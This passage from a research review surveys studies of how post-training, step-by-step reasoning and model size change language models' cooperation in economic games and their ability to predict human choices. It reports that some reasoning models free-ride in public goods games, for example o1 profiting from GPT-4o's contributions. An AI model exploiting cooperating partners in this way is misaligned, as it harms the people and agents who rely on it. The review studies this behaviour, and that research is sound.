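| Tülu 3 8B | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Zephyr 7B | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 7B | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 10% | 7% | 13% |

Only Zephyr's base model is near 50 per cent. In two other games it also stayed between 46 and 52 per cent whatever the payoffs, so it may well have been choosing almost at random in those games.

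The three base models that nearly always contributed in the public goods game may have been picking the first option listed rather than choosing to cooperate, as their play in the traveler's dilemma suggests. In that game, two players each claim a sum of money, and the lower claimant receives a bonus at the other's expense. The cooperative choice is a high claim, but on a scale from 0 to 100 the three models' claims averaged only 4, 32 and 27. A model that favoured the first option would produce both results if the cooperative option came first in the public goods game and last in the traveler's dilemma. The labels ran in that order in *The Memory Curse*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Liu and colleagues asked every checkpoint for a rationale before its choice, but they report no test with the options shuffled, which would settle the question.

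Leaving out the three families whose base models may have been picking the first option changes the result considerably. In the other four, average contributions rose from 28 per cent in the base models to 38 per cent after demonstrations and 47 per cent after preferences or rewards, so the overall fall in this game comes entirely from the three excluded families. Other findings are less affected. In a game about restraint in using a shared resource, cooperation in the same four families still fell, from 45 to 27 and then 25 per cent. The longer record also still reduced cooperation more after the two stages of post-training than in the base models, by about 5 and 6 points, although InternLM2 showed the opposite pattern.

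The evidence that post-training makes cooperation more sensitive to past rounds is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes models less cooperative overall. Training on text alone had evidently taught some base models to distinguish between two kinds of game. The base models of OLMo and Nemotron-Cascade gave almost nothing in a donation game, where giving always lowers the donor's payoff, but nearly always joined a project that paid off if enough others joined.

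### Predicting what people do

An agent that has to cooperate with people needs some idea of what they will do. Researchers can test this by measuring how much probability a model gives to the choices people made, which doesn't require the model to play.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) did this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments. It contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. The model reads a transcript up to the point where a participant responds, and the researchers record the probability it assigned to that response, penalizing lower probabilities more.

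They compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, and the base model did better in almost every pair. On average, models trained to follow instructions did 0.11 standard deviations worse than their base models, and those trained to reason did 0.14 worse. These effects are small but have grown. For instruction-trained Qwen models, the gap widened from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

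Overconfidence might seem to explain this. Suppose that 60 per cent of people cooperate in some situation. A model that gives cooperation a probability of 0.6 has an average penalty of

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67,

while one that gives it 0.99 has a penalty of 1.85. Yet both would guess "cooperate" and be right equally often. Binz and colleagues therefore also checked how often the models' best guesses were right, and the post-trained models did worse on that measure too. Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other details hardly helped either type of model.

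Psych-201 ranges from word recognition to gambling, and only a small part of it involves games between people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, focused on strategic choices. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions from bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. For each pair, they checked which model's probabilities correlated better with people's choices, excluding pairs in which neither model predicted well or either seldom gave a valid answer. They repeated the test with one-off games and choices between lotteries.

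| Human choices | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-off games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The advantage also shifted between models within games. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model was better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model was better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4. So the base models' advantage appeared once players had a history with each other, which is when reciprocity matters. When both models in a pair received the same prompt format, base models still won about five times as often as post-trained models.

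The count of wins sometimes overstates the difference. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and its companion game, the typical gap in correlation was between 0.04 and 0.11, depending on the size of the models. In bargaining it was between 0.22 and 0.36. Of the 235 comparisons in the games with several rounds, 97 came from Qwen models, so these are far from 235 independent results. The people had also played against language models or their recorded strategies, though they did not know this for certain.

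Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models expect people to behave as they should. "Should" could mean acting in the way human raters reward, which is to seem cooperative and fair, or making the game-theoretic choice, which has the highest payoff given what the other player does. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, these are opposites. The study's direct evidence concerns the game-theoretic meaning. In one-off games, post-trained models' predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the game-theoretic solution, compared with 0.28 for base models. The researchers did not measure what raters would have approved of, so post-training may have taught the models game theory as much as norms of cooperation and fairness.

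A model that is worse at predicting grudges may be a worse partner, since it will be slower to detect that a person is about to retaliate. But it will not necessarily hold more or fewer grudges itself.

Post-training does not weaken every social skill. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 open models stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while its owner is away, and tested whether the models could predict where the owner would look. Post-trained versions were more accurate than base models. By their estimate, instruction training would raise a score of 60 per cent to about 68. Tracking what another person believes is part of judging their intentions, but it is a different task from predicting whether they will forgive.

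### Reasoning and free-riding

Many developers also train models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two studies from 2025 found that models with this training gave less in public goods games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in a one-off game for four players. The game doubled all contributions and divided them equally among the players, so each player got back half of their own contribution. Each model made 100 decisions about contributing.

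| Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | Same model, extended thinking | 93 |

GPT-4o contributed only a third of the time when the researchers made it work through 15 steps. But GPT-4o had written the steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to make sure its own interest was served. A step like that specifies the conclusion, so part of the drop may come from the content of the reasoning rather than its length.

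Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o gradually contributed less, while o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50. Groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. As the theory of social dilemmas would predict, o1 did better than its partners but worse than it could have done among cooperators.

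*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game in which seven agents each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. The program multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them within each group. If all seven agents joined the same group, a contributor would get back only 0.23 of each token it contributed.

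Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 in the human experiment that the researchers adapted. GPT-4o averaged 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. The models that cooperated enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while all the models rewarded more often than they punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

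However, o3-mini gave more when it reasoned more. The researchers ran it at three levels of reasoning effort, and it gave 9.3 tokens at the lowest, 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single run, but the trend is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests.

Most of these pairs also differ in more than reasoning. For example, o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than having time to think. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the cleanest comparison, because the researchers could switch its extended thinking on and off, and it shows the smallest drop in cooperation. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash also shows a small drop in Affonso's data, from cooperating 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking to 26.5 per cent with it.

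The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of game. Better reasoning should make a model likelier to find that keeping the money earns the most in a one-off game, but also that cooperating can be worthwhile in a long one. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's one-off game, but it kept the simulated fishery going longest in the rich environment. Reasoning does not always help in longer games, however. In *The Memory Curse*, agents knew that their game would probably continue, but removing their written reasoning often lessened the damage from a long record. Much seems to depend on whether agents focus on past injuries or on what cooperation could still bring when they reason.

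### Size, developer and training goal

Some large post-trained models cooperate a great deal. Llama 3.3 70B matched people's contributions in the game with sanctions, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate in Affonso's comparison. So post-training does not necessarily erode cooperation, and the small models in CoopShift may not be typical.

Model size could be one reason, but it cannot explain the results in *The Memory Curse* on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92 to 21 per cent as the visible record grew from 2 rounds to 80, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed cooperative. But Gemma 3 12B, which is smaller than both, also stayed cooperative in that game. In a trust game, its cooperation fell from 51 to under 10 per cent.

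Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did, but developers differ in many ways at once, including the text, demonstrations and rewards they use in training. To find out which of these matters, researchers have to follow a single model through its training. Liu and colleagues did this with Nemotron-Cascade, for which seven successive checkpoints were available.

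| Latest training | Cooperation with forty visible rounds | Change from two visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 54.5% | −6.4 points |
| Demonstrations | 45.8% | −10.6 points |
| Human preferences | 38.7% | −19.9 points |
| Following instructions exactly | 55.9% | −11.7 points |
| Mathematics | 57.5% | −11.6 points |
| Programming | 55.5% | −7.5 points |
| Repairing software | 54.3% | −10.4 points |

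Training on human preferences, the stage most directly concerned with what people like, produced the lowest cooperation. The next stage rewarded the model for following explicit constraints in its answers. It raised the cooperation rate by 17 points, although it had no obvious connection with cooperation. The finished model cooperated about as often as the base model, but a longer record still reduced its cooperation more.

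Training affected other model families differently. Preference training raised Zephyr's public goods contributions from 54 to 89 per cent and lowered Tülu's from 38 to 30. Reward training cut contributions by DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, from 36 to 4 per cent, whereas mathematical training barely changed Nemotron-Cascade's overall cooperation. The name of a training method is evidently a poor guide to its effect. The particular examples and rewards, and what the model had already learned, probably matter more.

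Outside researchers cannot make this comparison for the leading commercial models, because the developers do not release the base versions. Researchers can measure that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates more than GPT-5 Nano, but they cannot determine which stage of training caused the difference.

### Training a model to cooperate

In the experiments above, cooperation changed as a side effect of training for something else. *The Memory Curse* also describes an attempt to change it on purpose. The researchers collected written reasoning from a public goods game and kept the examples of reasoning about the long-term consequences of a choice. They then added a small set of weights to Mistral-7B and trained those weights on the examples.

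With 80 visible rounds, the model's cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 points in four games, three of which were not used in training. It was probably not repeating a learned label, because the cooperative option had different labels in different games. Its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming held up. By comparison, NormGym's exercises in judging and choosing moves carried over only slightly to the full task of learning a norm.

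It is less clear what the model learned. The researchers selected examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to think ahead or just to cooperate. The researchers present the training as a test of their explanation, not as a remedy.

The gains carried over to new games but might not carry over to new partners. The players were copies of one model, so the test could not distinguish reciprocity from unconditional cooperation. Telling them apart would require a partner that defects for a while and then returns to cooperating.

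Another approach is to build cooperation into the reward. Li and Shirado cite earlier work in which algorithms overcame short-sighted self-interest through reinforcement learning with several agents, where each agent learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Choosing the right reward is difficult. Suppose a developer trains a model on single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and rewards it for its own points plus a fraction k of its partner's.

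| | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | 3 + 3k | 5 | k > 2/3 |
| Partner defects | 5k | 1 + k | k > 1/4 |

No fixed value of k rewards the model for treating partners as they treat it. If k is 0.5, the model does best by defecting on partners who cooperate and cooperating with those who defect, the reverse of reciprocity. If k is 1, it does best by cooperating with everyone, so any partner can exploit it.

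A penalty of 3 points for defecting on a cooperative partner would do so, because it would change the game as blame and guilt did in the earlier example of a norm. In repeated games, a model could also learn reciprocity from its own points alone if its training partners reward cooperation and punish defection. In either case, it might learn a habit that suits only its training partners. A fair test would use partners, payoffs and stories that were not in the training, including some stories in which nobody mentions points.

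Developers can also train a model on human behavior. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on Psych-101, an earlier and smaller collection of human experiments. When Binz and colleagues tested it on tasks outside its training set, its predictions of human responses improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). That is more than twice the average loss from instruction training, so further training does not have to make a model less human-like. The experiments added in Psych-201 include repeated two-player games and a public goods game, but the published gain is an average over many kinds of task, and the gain for cooperation could be larger or smaller.

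Centaur is trained to predict what people do, including when they hold grudges, free-ride or defect in the last round. A model that acted on these predictions would copy those habits as well as people's willingness to return favours. An agent that works with people would be more useful if it could anticipate grudges without holding them, which requires training its predictions and its conduct towards different goals.
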